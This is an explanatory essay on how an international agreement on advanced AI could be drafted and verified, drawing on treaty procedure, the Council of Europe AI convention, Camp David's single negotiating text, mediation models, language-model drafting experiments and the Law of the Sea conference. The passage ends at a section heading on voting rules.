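# Negotiating an international agreement on advanced AI: drafting procedures, verification and the role of companies

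## How international agreements are written, and what is different about advanced AI

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a set of commitments between governments about how developers build, test and release the most capable AI systems. The companies and public bodies that train these systems, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Proposals range from a common rule for reporting accidents to a limit on the computing power used to train a single model. As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement that limits frontier development appears to exist. Anyone drafting one has to learn from older negotiations on other subjects and from the draft agreements, company pledges and first diplomatic steps on AI.

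One treaty on AI has reached the signature stage. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable AI systems may become. It is still a useful example of how long the ordinary stages of a treaty take.

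### From mandate to amendment

A negotiation begins with a mandate, in which governments decide that talks should start, on what subject and often by what date. They also choose a forum, which determines who takes part and how decisions are made. If two governments negotiate alone, each has a veto. Talks within a standing organisation involve its members and follow its rules. The AI convention was negotiated within the Council of Europe, in talks that began in 2022, according to a Ukrainian legal news report, Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The drafting body included the Council's 46 members, the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, along with people from civil society and academia, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

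The pen-holder, the person or body that writes and revises the draft, may be a government, a secretariat or the chair of the talks. Because delegations argue over the wording in front of them, the pen-holder has considerable influence over what they discuss. If each side arrives with its own draft, negotiators can spend months reconciling the two. American mediators avoided this at Camp David in 1978 by keeping control of one draft, known as a single negotiating text. Large conferences often work on a rolling text, which the negotiating body updates each session, leaving disputed wording in square brackets. A draft may keep both "shall" and "should" in brackets for a year, since "shall" creates a duty and "should" only recommends. If delegations cannot agree on the bracketed wording, the chair may offer a chair's text, a clean draft that settles the disputes by the chair's own judgement and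 is offered as a package.

Adoption fixes the wording of an agreement. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty about treaties, the default is that all the states that drew up a text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority picks another rule. Many conferences prefer consensus, which means adopting a text without a vote because no party formally objects, so every participant has a possible veto.

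States then sign the treaty, which normally binds them to very little. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can sign without special authorisation. Anyone else generally needs "full powers", a document from their government authorising them to sign. An unauthorised signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. A state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime, but it does not yet have to carry the treaty out.

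That duty begins once a state has ratified the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, and the treaty has entered into force. The gap after signature gives states time to seek approval at home and pass the laws they will need, as the United Nations' handbook for drafters, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), explains. The European Parliament approved the AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

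Drafters choose the condition for a treaty's entry into force, and that choice can determine whether the treaty succeeds. Examples in the UN handbook range from two ratifications, for a 1956 convention on slavery, to sixty, for the International Criminal Court. Some treaties name states that must ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs all 44 of the states it lists, so any one of them can block it. Other treaties require the parties to account for a minimum share of the activity being regulated. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990.

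An AI treaty could borrow this device and count shares of the world's computing power, though computing power is no easier to count than the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. That treaty's condition for entry into force referred to "estimated global consumption" of the chemicals, a phrase the drafters had not defined. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty, had to obtain confirmation of the figures before he could announce that it was in force.

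The AI convention's condition for entry into force is modest by comparison. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). By September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, 2026). The EU is not one of the Council's 46 members, so the convention still lacked all three member ratifications and was not in force four years after the talks began.

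Changing a treaty can take as long as making one. Amendments usually need fresh ratifications and bind only the states that accept them, so two versions of the same treaty may be in force at once. Drafters try to avoid this by putting technical detail in annexes that are easier to amend. Under the test-ban treaty, a full amendment requires a conference at which no party votes against it, and then ratification by every state that voted in favour. An administrative or technical change has a simpler procedure but can still take about a year. The treaty's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after notification.

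### Treaties, declarations and voluntary commitments

A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its title. Definitions from the UN's treaty collection, reproduced by ITCILO, the training centre of the International Labour Organization, add two conditions: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, and they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties. A company has no such power. It can sign a cooperation agreement with an international body, as Microsoft did with the Council of Europe in 2026, but its signature does not make the agreement a treaty.

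A political declaration records what governments say they want or intend. According to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not mean to create binding obligations. The infosheet's counter-example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose provisions have since become binding as customary law (practice that states accept as legally required). That took decades and very wide agreement, so it is a poor model for advanced AI, where agreement is needed sooner. Because a declaration creates no treaty duties, governments can also invite companies to sign it.

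A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or government makes about its own behaviour. A company can make one immediately, without any parliament's approval, and can usually withdraw it just as easily. International law provides no remedy if the company breaks it, though national law may, for instance if the company misled its customers or investors.

A binding treaty can achieve less in practice than the word "binding" suggests. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that for now works mainly as a signal. Governments earn credit for signing it, but its terms are broad enough, and its institutions distant enough, that they need not make immediate changes at home. Jimoh's point is fair, but signing the convention still places a signatory's limited duty on governments, which a declaration could not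 have done.

### How a treaty reaches a company

States are the parties to a treaty, so a treaty normally binds companies only through national law. A government that accepts a ceiling on training runs needs a statute that lets it impose the ceiling on firms in its territory. It usually also needs a national authority to apply the treaty to companies and people inside the country and report to the treaty organisation. A company that ignores the ceiling breaks the statute rather than the treaty, because the treaty's obligations fall on the state. Under article 27 of the Vienna Convention, the state cannot use a gap in its own law to justify breaking the treaty.

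The general rules on when a state is responsible for a private company's conduct are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. By default, private conduct is not the state's conduct. Neither incorporation in the country nor state ownership is enough by itself to change this. Attribution, the legal term for treating someone's act as an act of the state, requires a closer link. The company must be exercising governmental powers that the law has given it or acting on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, or the government must adopt the conduct as its own.

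When Nicaragua sued the United States over the contra rebels, the International Court of Justice ruled that heavy subsidies and other support did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. The United States would have been responsible for the abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which they took place. By the same reasoning, a government that subsidises a developer's data centres and buys its models is not responsible for everything the developer does, but it is responsible for a forbidden training run that it orders the developer to carry out.

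A state can also be at fault for its own inaction, under what lawyers call due diligence. If private persons seize an embassy, the host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. For AI, this route probably matters more than attribution, and its effect depends heavily on how the agreement is worded. If a clause forbids states to train models above some size, a private developer could exceed the limit without putting any state in breach. If the clause instead obliges each state to prevent such training by anyone on its territory, a state is in breach when its officials knowingly ignore it.

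AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If a government deploys an agent and the agent does something a treaty forbids, it is not settled whose act that is. The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* argues for attributing the act to the deploying state, through an updated reading of the Commission's articles. It leaves agents that private companies deploy, which are a large part of the problem, for later work.

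### What is different about advanced AI

During the Cold War, governments owned the missiles they bargained over. In advanced AI, a few companies hold the specialised chips, much of the expertise and the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Governments are therefore bargaining over things they neither own nor fully see. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes an executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and it rejects mandatory licensing. A government that relies on voluntary cooperation can promise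 other governments little about what its companies will do next year.

AI also develops faster than treaties are ratified. Talks on the Council of Europe convention began in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the convention was still awaiting ratifications when governments were already worrying about AI agents. Numbers in a treaty would quickly become outdated. Several national rules and drafts use a compute threshold to identify the most powerful models, applying to training runs that use more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). GCSP reports that South Korea's rules and a Chinese standards framework both use a figure near 10²⁶ FLOP. It favours an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, combined with capability tests and reviewed as algorithms improve. The review is essential because better algorithms need less computation to reach the same capability. The figure would naturally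 go in an annex, but an amendment procedure that takes a year may be too slow.

A developer's compliance with a limit is hard to prove because the relevant facts (what it is training, on how many chips, by what method) are commercial secrets and sometimes military ones. An inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also learn enough to copy the work. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this as a trade-off between security and transparency, and most proposals for verification inside data centres are meant to ease it. The article suggests building agents that follow their users' instructions except where an action would breach a designated treaty, which could reduce the need to monitor how each state uses them. This depends on unfinished technical work, and each side would still need proof that the other's agents were built this way.

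The United States and China host most of the leading developers. If either stays out of a treaty, much of frontier AI development falls outside it, and China took no part in drafting the Council of Europe convention. GCSP sees the two powers converging on a short list of extreme risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over autonomous systems. Their governments agreed in 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. But some of the evidence for convergence comes from frameworks published by companies and research institutes, and agreeing that a danger exists falls far short of accepting limits that a rival can check. A deal between two states would also leave out countries such as India, where, according to the same GCSP piece, the debate is more about who gets access to frontier models.

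Negotiators distinguish a party's position, which is what it demands, from its interest, which is the reason for the demand. A government may take the position that no foreign inspector will enter its data centres because its interest is in keeping model weights and military work secret. That position leaves nothing to discuss, but the interest might be compatible with managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that lets inspectors answer their question while the site protects unrelated secrets. Each party also has a no-deal alternative, the best it can do if the talks fail, and it has no reason to sign anything worse. A state that believes it is winning the race in AI can carry on without a deal, which will look attractive until it comes to fear an accident or a rival's breakthrough. For a state that is behind, a promised share in the benefits of AI may make a deal better than no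 deal.

Four questions make it possible to compare a summit of three leaders with a conference of 150 states, or either of them with a pledge that companies write for themselves:

- Who held the pen?
- Whose consent did the text need, on paper and in practice?
- How did anyone check compliance, meaning whether the parties kept their obligations, and what followed if they did not?
- What did companies do: did they draft, advise, lobby, sign or open their doors to inspectors?

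## Camp David, 1978: how a single negotiating text works

In September 1978, President Jimmy Carter spent thirteen days at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, with President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel. Israel had held Egypt's Sinai peninsula, the West Bank and the Gaza Strip since the 1967 war. Sadat wanted Sinai back and some visible gain for the Palestinians. Begin wanted peace with Egypt and meant to keep the West Bank. The summit ended with two short framework agreements, one mainly about the West Bank and Gaza and the other about Sinai, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty the following March.

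The Americans kept control of the drafting. Only Begin and Sadat had to consent at the summit, though Begin needed approval from Israel's parliament afterwards, and companies took no part. An agreement on AI would involve more parties and facts that are harder to check, but a case this small makes it easier to see how a single negotiating text works and where it fails.

### Thirteen days of drafting

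Carter first planned to put the two leaders in a room together. According to *Camp David Negotiations* (Eilts, Lewis and colleagues, 1994), a discussion among former members of the American team, he expected them to clear up their misunderstandings and agree on principles within two or three days. William Quandt, who worked on the National Security Council staff, remembered wondering whether they had all come for "group therapy".

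The plan failed almost at once. On 6 September Sadat presented a paper that set out the hardest version of the Arab position. Begin complained the next morning that it read like a victor's terms. He wanted Sadat to withdraw it, but Carter persuaded him to call it unacceptable instead. Yet according to a note in the State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, Sadat had also given Carter three typed pages of concessions he was prepared to make, so Begin was arguing against a position that Sadat did not expect to keep. After two more bitter meetings on 7 September the leaders stopped negotiating face to face, and the Americans carried proposals between their cabins.

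On 8 September Carter told each leader that the Americans would write a draft. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the American team describes how his delegation worked in two groups. A political group around Carter dealt with the senior Egyptians and Israelis, while five experts under Secretary of State Cyrus Vance followed both delegations' thinking and looked for wording to bridge their differences. One of the experts, Harold Saunders, produced an early version on 9 September. His *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State* reads as if the summit had already succeeded. It states that the leaders "have agreed on the following framework for peace" and leaves a blank for the closing date.

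The Israelis received the American draft on the afternoon of Sunday 10 September, came back that evening and argued over it until three in the morning. Vance recorded on a master copy which Israeli changes to accept and which to reject. Later that morning Carter took Sadat through a revised version. The Egyptians considered it a retreat from earlier American positions and complained that it did not clearly mention withdrawal from Sinai. They handed over written comments the next day, and the Americans revised again.

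*Getting to Yes* (1981), the handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury that made the method famous, gives a total of about 23 drafts. Quandt remembered "some twenty versions". The official record gives no figure, and any total depends on what counts as a draft, because the Americans were revising two documents.

Carter wrote the first Sinai text himself, on a yellow pad, on 12 September. Sadat read it in about fifteen minutes and asked for two changes, to the width of a demilitarised zone and to the timing. The West Bank text was much harder. Samuel Lewis, then the ambassador to Israel, said on the panel with Eilts and colleagues that collecting comments and rewriting could not resolve the basic disagreement. Begin was convinced Israel should never leave the territory, and Sadat needed Israel to commit in principle to withdrawing.

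So Carter changed the procedure by asking each leader to name one senior adviser. On 13 September he spent almost eleven hours redrafting with Aharon Barak, Israel's attorney general, and the Egyptian diplomat Osama el-Baz. Vance continued with the same two men the next day. Each adviser then had to persuade his own leader to accept the result. Begin trusted Barak as a jurist, and Lewis thought Begin accepted wording from him that he would have refused from Carter or Sadat.

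On 15 September Sadat decided to go home. He told Vance that if he signed a text with Carter and Begin did not, the concessions in it would become the starting point for the next negotiation. Carter persuaded him to stay until Sunday, and meanwhile had Quandt prepare a speech announcing that the talks had failed. The dispute over Israeli settlements in Sinai ended when Begin agreed to let the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, decide whether to remove them. The Americans also pledged to consult Israel on help with moving two Sinai airbases to the Negev desert. Begin and Sadat signed on the night of 17 September. Eleven days later the Knesset approved the agreements by 84 votes to 19.

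Compliance with the Sinai terms was easy to judge because Israeli forces were either behind an agreed line or not. A multinational force later monitored the limits on troops and weapons. Israel completed its withdrawal in April 1982. The West Bank agreement had no comparable test of compliance.

### The procedure, step by step

Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had some part in choosing the method. He told The Harvard Crimson that Vance asked him during a tennis match about the coming talks, and that he urged the negotiators to start from one conciliatory draft instead of two opposed ones. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits him with creating the method, but Fisher and Ury credited Louis Sohn, an international lawyer at Harvard. At the time of Camp David, the Law of the Sea conference was already using a version of the method among some 150 states.

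Fisher and Ury describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The mediator asks each party about its interests.
2. The mediator writes a rough draft. Nobody is committed to it, including the mediator.
3. Each party explains what is wrong with the draft. The mediator does not ask anyone to accept it.
4. The mediator rewrites the draft in the light of the criticism and shows it to the parties again, repeating this for as long as the text keeps improving.
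5. When the mediator can find no further improvement, the parties receive a final text and answer yes or no.

The third step removes much of the difficulty of ordinary bargaining, in which a negotiator offers a concession before knowing what will come back, and the other side can accept it and ask for more. Criticism is less risky. A delegate who complains that a clause would expose military secrets concedes nothing and tells the mediator something useful. Each government makes one large decision at the end, when it can see everything it would give and get. On 15 September, Sadat worried that he might make that decision alone.

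Harvard decision theorist Howard Raiffa graphed the process in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). One axis measures how good a draft is for Israel and the other how good it is for Egypt, so every draft is a point. The first draft is poor for both sides. With each revision, the drafters try to improve the text for at least one side without harming the other, which moves the point up, to the right, or both. Eventually they reach a frontier, where any change that helps one side hurts the other. Economists call a text on this frontier Pareto-efficient.

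Let u<sub>i</sub>(x) be the value of draft x to party i, and d<sub>i</sub> the value of that party's no-deal alternative. Draft y is a joint gain over draft x if u<sub>i</sub>(y) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(x) for every party, with strict inequality for at least one. A draft is efficient if no joint gain over it exists. A party has reason to sign only if u<sub>i</sub>(x) ≥ d<sub>i</sub>. Early drafts may be worse than no deal for every party, which does no harm because nobody has to sign them.

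The graph also shows the limits of drafting. Near the frontier, the parties are arguing over how to divide the gains, and better wording helps the mediator little. A mediator with money or influence can create options that the two parties did not have between themselves, as the Americans did with the airbases. But if no available text is better for both parties than their no-deal alternatives, the mediator cannot find one that both will accept. *Why Camp David II Failed* (2012) explains the collapse of the 2000 Israeli–Palestinian summit as a negotiation without such a zone of possible agreement.

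### An invented example with two states and a group of firms

Suppose states A and B are negotiating an AI agreement whose current draft requires developers to report only their largest training runs. A group of firms, F, would have to carry it out. The drafter is considering three changes: a lower reporting threshold, on-site inspection, and confidentiality rules for the inspectors (a simple form of managed access). The table scores every combination of these changes against the current draft, which is set at zero. In this example, each party rejects any combination that leaves it worse off than the current draft.

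| Changes to the draft | State A | State B | Firms | Who rejects it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Lower threshold | −10 | +40 | −5 | A and the firms |
| Inspection | +30 | −15 | −30 | B and the firms |
| Confidentiality rules | −5 | 0 | +40 | A |
| Threshold and inspection | +20 | +25 | −35 | The firms |
| Threshold and confidentiality | −15 | +40 | +35 | A |
| Inspection and confidentiality | +25 | −15 | +10 | B |
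| All three | +15 | +25 | +5 | Nobody |

If the chair puts the changes to a vote one at a time, all three fail and the draft stays as it is. The two states could agree on the lower threshold together with inspection, but the firms would lose 35 points. Only the full package leaves everyone better off, and a drafter would be unlikely to find it by asking for votes. Asking the firms what is wrong with the inspection clause might reveal their worry about trade secrets, which a "no" vote would not.

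The firms have no vote on a treaty, so the states could sign the two-part deal anyway. The states would then depend on unhappy firms for access to buildings, records and staff. If the firms' resistance cut the value of inspection to A from 30 points to less than 10, A would lose from the deal as well. One reason to consult the firms is to find out before signing whether this would happen.

Simple addition is unrealistic in one respect, because confidentiality rules for inspectors are worth little to the firms if there are no inspectors. If we set the value of those rules to zero in packages without inspection, two rows of the table change, but the full package is still the only one that everybody gains from. In a long agreement, however, many clauses depend on one another like this, and the drafter can't list every combination.

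### What the formal models found

*Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations* (Harri Ehtamo, Eero Kettunen and Raimo Hämäläinen, 2001) describes how a mediator could look for changes that benefit every party without learning their full preferences. The method suits terms that can vary by degree, such as a compute threshold or the notice an inspector must give. The mediator starts from a tentative agreement, asks each party in which direction it would most like to move, and uses the answers to work out a direction that improves the agreement for all of them. Each party then picks its favourite point along that line. The mediator moves to the nearest of those points, so that no party is taken past its favourite, and repeats the process from there.

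With two parties, each party's preferred direction can be drawn as an arrow of length one. A small step along the sum of the two arrows helps both parties unless the arrows point in exactly opposite directions, in which case no small step can help both. With smooth preferences and diminishing returns, repeating the step leads to an efficient agreement. Which efficient agreement it reaches depends on the starting point, so it may not be the fairest one. The method also depends on the parties answering honestly, and it works less well for yes-or-no clauses, which can't be changed in small steps.

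Mark Klein, Peyman Faratin, Hiroki Sayama and Yaneer Bar-Yam studied the yes-or-no case in *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003). They simulated contracts with 100 clauses, each of which could be included or left out, giving 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possible versions. The value of a clause to a party depended on which other clauses were present. A computer mediator started with a random contract and repeatedly proposed a changed version to two simulated parties. If both voted yes, the new version became the current text.

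The results depended on how the parties voted. A stubborn party accepted only versions that it preferred to the current one. A flexible party also accepted some losses, with probability e<sup>−L/T</sup> for a loss L. T fell as the talks went on, so the party accepted losses less and less often. Stubborn voting worked well enough when clauses were independent. When clauses interacted, two stubborn parties got stuck on mediocre contracts, because they could reach a better one only through versions that at least one of them would reject. Two flexible parties came close to the highest possible total benefit.

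A stubborn party facing a flexible one did best of all, taking most of the gains, while the flexible party ended up worse off than if both had been stubborn. Each party therefore had a reason to be stubborn whatever the other did, even though both would have done better if both had been flexible. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the invented example, suppose A accepts the lower threshold first and loses 10 points, expecting inspection to follow. B has gained 40 points and would lose 15 by allowing inspection, so it votes no, and A gets nothing to offset its loss.

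Klein and colleagues' remedy was to make the mediator flexible instead of the parties. Parties marked their votes as strong or weak, and the mediator could let one side's strong yes outweigh the other's weak no, while keeping the number of times each side was overruled roughly equal. Governments would hardly let a mediator overrule them on a clause that takes effect at once, but they might allow it in a provisional draft that they could still refuse as a whole, as Fisher and Ury's final yes-or-no decision allows. The simulation is good evidence that voting clause by clause can trap a negotiation. It is weaker evidence about how diplomats behave, because the simulated parties could not explain an objection or propose their own clauses.

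### Language models as drafters

A language model can turn dozens of comments into a new text in seconds, while a human drafter takes hours or days, and it can produce many versions to choose from. Tessler, Bakker, Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), using a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

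Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. One model generated candidate statements for the group, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then chose a winner from the predicted rankings. Participants criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticism to revise it. This is close to Fisher and Ury's loop, except that the system predicts everyone's reaction before anyone sees the draft.

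More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Groups were less divided after the process than before it, and the revised statements gave weight to dissenting comments instead of only repeating the majority's view. The human mediators were members of the public with a financial incentive to do well, so the result does not establish that the system could have outperformed Vance's team.

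De, Bakker, Baxter and Saveski applied a related design to fact-checking on the social network X in *Supernotes* (2024). Their system combined several users' notes on a misleading post into candidate versions of a single note, then used a simulated jury of varied raters to choose the best version. Readers preferred the combined note to the best existing one about three-quarters of the time.

Today's models write far better than the ones in either experiment, so prose quality is no longer the main doubt. The participants had no government instructions, no secrets to protect and nothing to lose from being frank. Delegates to an AI negotiation would have all of these concerns. They would also be typing their private priorities into a system built by a company that the agreement might regulate, and whose home government might be a party. It would be safer for each delegation to run an open-weight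 model (one that anyone can download) on its own computers and treat the output as suggestions to a human pen-holder. That would protect secrets better, though a model can still favour one side's assumptions without its users noticing.

### Objections to the method

The drafter has interests too. Carter had an election ahead of him, and Strieff argues in *President and Peacemaker* that he increasingly put political needs ahead of diplomatic aims as his term went on. Carter's diary shows that he thought Begin unreasonable. The order in which the two sides saw the American text also mattered, because the Israelis saw it first and Sadat received a version that already contained some of their changes.

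A drafter's strongest power may be to leave things out. Egypt wanted the return of Sinai tied to progress for the Palestinians. Saunders told the panel with Eilts and colleagues that his first draft contained a sentence making that link, but that it dropped out after comments from his American colleagues. His account suggests that this happened before the Egyptians saw the text. If so, they had no chance to defend the sentence. The link remained in dispute through the treaty talks months later.

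The right to refuse the final text gives each party only limited protection. Defenders of the method correctly answer that a drafter who wants signatures has to satisfy both parties, but in the invented example a drafter could shift up to 25 points from B to the other parties before B had reason to refuse. The parties would be better protected if they chose the drafter, and if the drafter explained which comments were accepted and why. Vance's master copy recorded such decisions for the Americans, and a chair could show a similar record to everyone. In an AI negotiation, a drafter from the United States or China would be writing rules for its own country's companies. A drafter from a third country would be more neutral but would lack inducements like the airbases the United States offered Israel.

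The wording of a first draft also tends to last. Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler's *First Offers as Anchors* (2001) found that opening offers in simulated negotiations pulled the final price towards them. At Camp David, the opening sentence of Saunders's draft survived almost word for word in the United Nations' *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (1978). Carter's Sinai draft first gave Israeli forces between six and nine months to pull back to an agreed line, as the first stage of their withdrawal. He then changed the six to a three, as the crossings-out reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations* show, and Begin and Sadat signed an agreement with the wording "three months and nine months".

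Still, the first draft did not determine the important terms. Begin insisted on separating Sinai from the West Bank, and the Americans split one document into two. Carter crossed out a reference to diplomatic, economic and cultural relations, but it was restored in the signed text. Galinsky and Mussweiler also found that negotiators could resist the influence of an opening offer by concentrating on their own targets or on the other side's alternatives. A drafter can help by asking the parties about their interests before writing and by leaving contested numbers blank. If the first draft of an AI agreement includes the figure 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, delegations will probably spend the talks haggling around it, even if nobody had a good reason for choosing it.

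The method also depends on what the parties choose to reveal. In the invented example, suppose the firms claim that they would lose 40 points from inspection instead of 30. The full package now appears to leave them 5 points worse off, so the drafter adds a clause that gives the firms 10 points and takes 10 from B. The true result becomes +15 for each party, and the firms have gained 10 points by exaggerating. But if A and B had also understated their gains, by 20 and 30 points respectively, the original package would have appeared to leave every party 5 points worse off. The drafter might have abandoned a deal that was good for all three.

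No procedure entirely removes the temptation to exaggerate. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a version of this for a buyer and a seller. If each side's valuation is private and their possible valuations overlap, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place. A drafter can limit the damage by asking for reasons as well as demands, since "this would expose our model weights" is easier to test than "our loss is 40". A believable final offer also helps, because a party that exaggerates then risks losing the deal. Sadat went further and was willing to give Carter his concessions in advance, but this depended on personal trust that American and Chinese negotiators are unlikely to have.

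Vague wording did the most serious damage at Camp David. Begin objected to language about the "inadmissibility" of acquiring territory by war, which appears in the preamble to UN Security Council Resolution 242. The signed framework leaves the phrase out but bases the settlement on Resolution 242 "in all its parts", so each leader could tell his public that he had won. Both also accepted "autonomy" for the Palestinians, which Begin took to mean narrow powers over people and Sadat took to mean broad powers over people and land.

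The usual defence of ambiguity is that it buys time. Leaders sometimes sign what they cannot yet explain at home, and without ambiguity there might have been no agreement on Sinai either. That is a fair account of the Sinai half, but on the West Bank the disagreement came back within days. Carter believed Begin had promised to freeze new settlements for as long as the autonomy talks lasted, and Begin never accepted that he had. Saunders, whose job was to win over Jordan and the Palestinians, thought this dispute did more than anything else to undo the West Bank agreement.

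Later drafts became looser still. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State* contains what appears to be Egypt's account of the exchange of letters that followed. In that account, the date for Palestinian elections slipped from three months to six and then to a year, and went from being fixed to being a target that the parties might not meet.

Writing disagreements down, as the parties also did at Camp David, is a better way to handle them. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the final day records that nine letters accompanied the frameworks. In some, the leaders set out conflicting positions on Jerusalem and the Sinai settlements, and in another Carter acknowledged that Begin understood "West Bank" to mean "Judea and Samaria". The letters on Sinai worked because the parties had also agreed that the Knesset would decide the settlements question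 within two weeks. No letter settled how long the West Bank freeze would last. An AI agreement that requires "adequate safeguards" without naming who judges them would leave a similar gap, which the parties might discover only after an accident.

A single text also improves only for the parties who get to criticise it. Jordan and the Palestinians were absent from Camp David. At one point the Americans noticed that they had written what Jordan would do, and changed the text to say that Jordan would be invited. Neither ever joined the talks, and Egypt tried to represent the Palestinians instead. Quandt called this a fatal flaw, because Egypt could not make concessions on their behalf without unacceptable political risk. A government that speaks for its AI companies without consulting them may be able to sign for them, but it will know less than they do about which terms they can carry out.

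## The Law of the Sea conference, 1973–1994: one text among some 150 states

The difficulty at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea was that almost every state took part, whereas Camp David had left out people who would have to live with the agreement. Between 1973 and 1982, about 150 governments negotiated one convention on territorial waters, passage through straits, fishing, pollution, marine research and mining on the deep seabed. From 1975, the conference's chairs drafted the text. The convention had 166 parties by 2014, but the United States voted against it in 1982 and has never joined.

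The Americans objected to the rules for seabed mining, an industry that did not yet exist. Lumps called nodules, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie several kilometres down on the ocean floor. In the 1970s a few companies, nearly all from rich countries, were developing the technology to collect them. Most governments at the conference had no such companies and little idea what a mine would cost or earn. Many governments that want a say over frontier AI are in a similar position.

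### A conference without a draft

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed reserving the deep seabed for peaceful use and for everyone's benefit. In 1970 the General Assembly declared it "the common heritage of mankind" and called a conference to write the rules.

A UN conference of this kind normally started from draft articles by the International Law Commission, as the first Law of the Sea conference did in 1958. This time the General Assembly gave the preparation to a committee of governments. Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador and later the conference's president, points out with some exasperation in *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III* that the committee had 91 members and open-ended meetings. It gave the conference a list of 25 subjects and many rival proposals, but no draft.

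According to Edward McWhinney's *The Codifying Conference as an Instrument of International Law-Making*, the first working session, at Caracas in 1974, brought together some 5,000 delegates and observers for ten weeks and produced no agreement. The next session opened in Geneva on 17 March 1975. Early in the session the president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, suggested that the chair of each main committee write a unified text, to which every delegation could then propose changes. In April, with the talks still deadlocked, he pressed the conference to adopt this approach. According to the United Nations' *Provisional Summary Record of the Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting*, he thought the need was greatest in the committee on coastal waters and straits, since the other two had already begun drafting such texts.

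On 18 April 1975, the conference agreed to have the chairs draft a negotiating text. They had no instructions on substance and could choose among the existing proposals or write their own, according to a United Nations history (2014). Delegations tried to influence them. The Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries, sent one of the chairs draft articles on the exclusive economic zone, a belt of sea in which the coastal state controls the resources. The group had not yet reached a consensus on these articles, according to the covering letter to its *Working Paper on the Exclusive Economic Zone* (1975).

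Three weeks after the decision, delegates went home with the Informal Single Negotiating Text. Delegations now had one text to criticise, and the conference revised it for the next seven years. Michael Lake, in *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*, thought it mostly gave delegates something to show for their trip, and he was right that agreement was still far off.

| Date | Text | Who wrote it |
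|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Informal Single Negotiating Text | Each committee chair wrote one part; the president added a part on disputes |
| 1976 | Revised Single Negotiating Text | The same officers, still working separately |
| 1977 | Informal Composite Negotiating Text | The president and the three chairs, as a team |
| 1979 and April 1980 | Two revisions of the composite text | The same team, using reports from negotiating groups |
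| August 1980 | Draft Convention (Informal Text) | The same team |
| August 1981 | Official draft convention | The same team; the conference then made the draft official |

The conference called its draft "informal" for six years because delegations can formally propose amendments to an official draft and demand votes on them. The delay kept members discussing the text instead of voting on it.

### The rules for changing the text

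Jens Evensen's *Working methods and procedures in the Third United Nations Conference* (1986) identifies consensus, the package deal and a gentleman's agreement on voting as the three cornerstones of the conference's procedure. Evensen was a Norwegian minister who led several of the negotiating groups.

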